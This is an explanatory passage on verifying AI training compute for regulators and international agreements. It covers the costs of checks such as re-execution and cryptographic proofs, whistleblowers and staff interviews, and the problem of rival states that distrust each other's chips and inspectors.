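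Nobody appears to have published the full cost of a comparable system for AI compute, but a rough calculation shows which parts would be expensive. The earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 90 days uses 43.2 million chip-hours, which cost about $86 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The table gives the cost of the extra or lost chip time for several checks described earlier.

| Check | Share of the run's compute | Cost |
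|---|---|---|
| Nine test jobs of 21 minutes on all the chips | 0.15% | $126,000 |
| Repeating 300 of a million steps, with a saved copy of the model before each | 0.03% | $26,000 |
| Repeating 300 stretches of 1,000 steps, with only a thousand saved copies | 30% | $26 million |
| Proving one step in a thousand cryptographically | About 7% | $6 million |
| Running the whole job in confidential computing mode | At least 10% | $8.6 million |

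Any company that could pay for the training run could afford the test jobs. Re-execution is also cheap if the operator saves enough copies of the model, but storing them would add to the cost. The figure for cryptographic proofs is the least certain because it is based on overhead measured for inference rather than training.

These figures leave out staff, secure buildings and the monitors themselves. METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and did not include verifying a compute total. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but in much broader work than a compute regulator would need.

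A levy on large developers could pay for the inspections. A levy of half a percent of the cost of the example run would raise about $430,000. Developers would still pay, as power plants do, but the regulator would assign the inspectors and set a fee high enough for them to do the work properly.

### What employees know

A chip can record how many operations it performed, but an engineer knows what those operations were for, which helps decide whether they count towards the EU's total. Employees may also know about an undeclared rented cluster, or about training code written to distort a meter's readings, much as the contractor's staff knew about the tampering at Berkshire Power.

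Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple and, unlike most of the technical methods, close to ready. Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If 50 employees knew about a hidden training run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. If only five knew, it would be about 10%. The 2% is invented, and employees influence each other, so a loyal or frightened team could keep a secret much longer than this calculation suggests.

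Interviews don't depend on anyone volunteering. An inspector could ask several engineers separately which clusters they had used, in what number format and for how long, then compare their answers with each other and with the monitor's records. METR held about fifteen interviews during its study at Anthropic. But people can agree on a story beforehand, and some are good liars. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

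### When states don't trust each other

A domestic regulator has advantages over a foreign inspector. It can fine a company, demand its records and protect employees who speak up. It can also choose a chip manufacturer or laboratory it trusts, and the company generally has to accept the choice. It could probably start with signed chip readings, cloud bills and visits, even though a government with enough time and money might falsify them.

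Two rival states would have no common authority to make that choice. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs. China might fear that American chips contained hidden functions for spying or for disabling the chips. The United States might fear that China had altered the chips in its data centres, or had made its own with counters that recorded too little computation. A manufacturer's signature would reassure only the side that trusted the manufacturer.

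Baker and colleagues therefore rely more on equipment that both sides can examine. Both states could approve a design for devices on the cables between chips, or for power meters beside them, and engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. To check the chips themselves, researchers would need a reliable way to scan the finished circuits and confirm that they match the published design. Both sides would also need small, jointly guarded computing clusters to rerun declared work without stealing each other's models.

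An operator would worry even more about equipment that can switch chips off as well as monitor them. For such equipment, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Employee whistleblowers are harder to rely on in this setting, because a state can punish them or keep them from reaching a foreign inspector. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without the other side's permission, but their findings are difficult to use in public. A government that revealed its evidence might expose how it was collected, and other countries would have trouble checking the claim.

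Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features on chips, devices on network cables, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each could eventually provide useful evidence by itself, so a state that distrusts one layer could still rely on others. But they expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

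An inspected state could also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation and as a sign that the state had something to hide, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. EPA's missing-data rules follow similar logic. But EPA can enforce its rules against a power plant, whereas a treaty partner would have to rely on sanctions or the threat to resume its own training.
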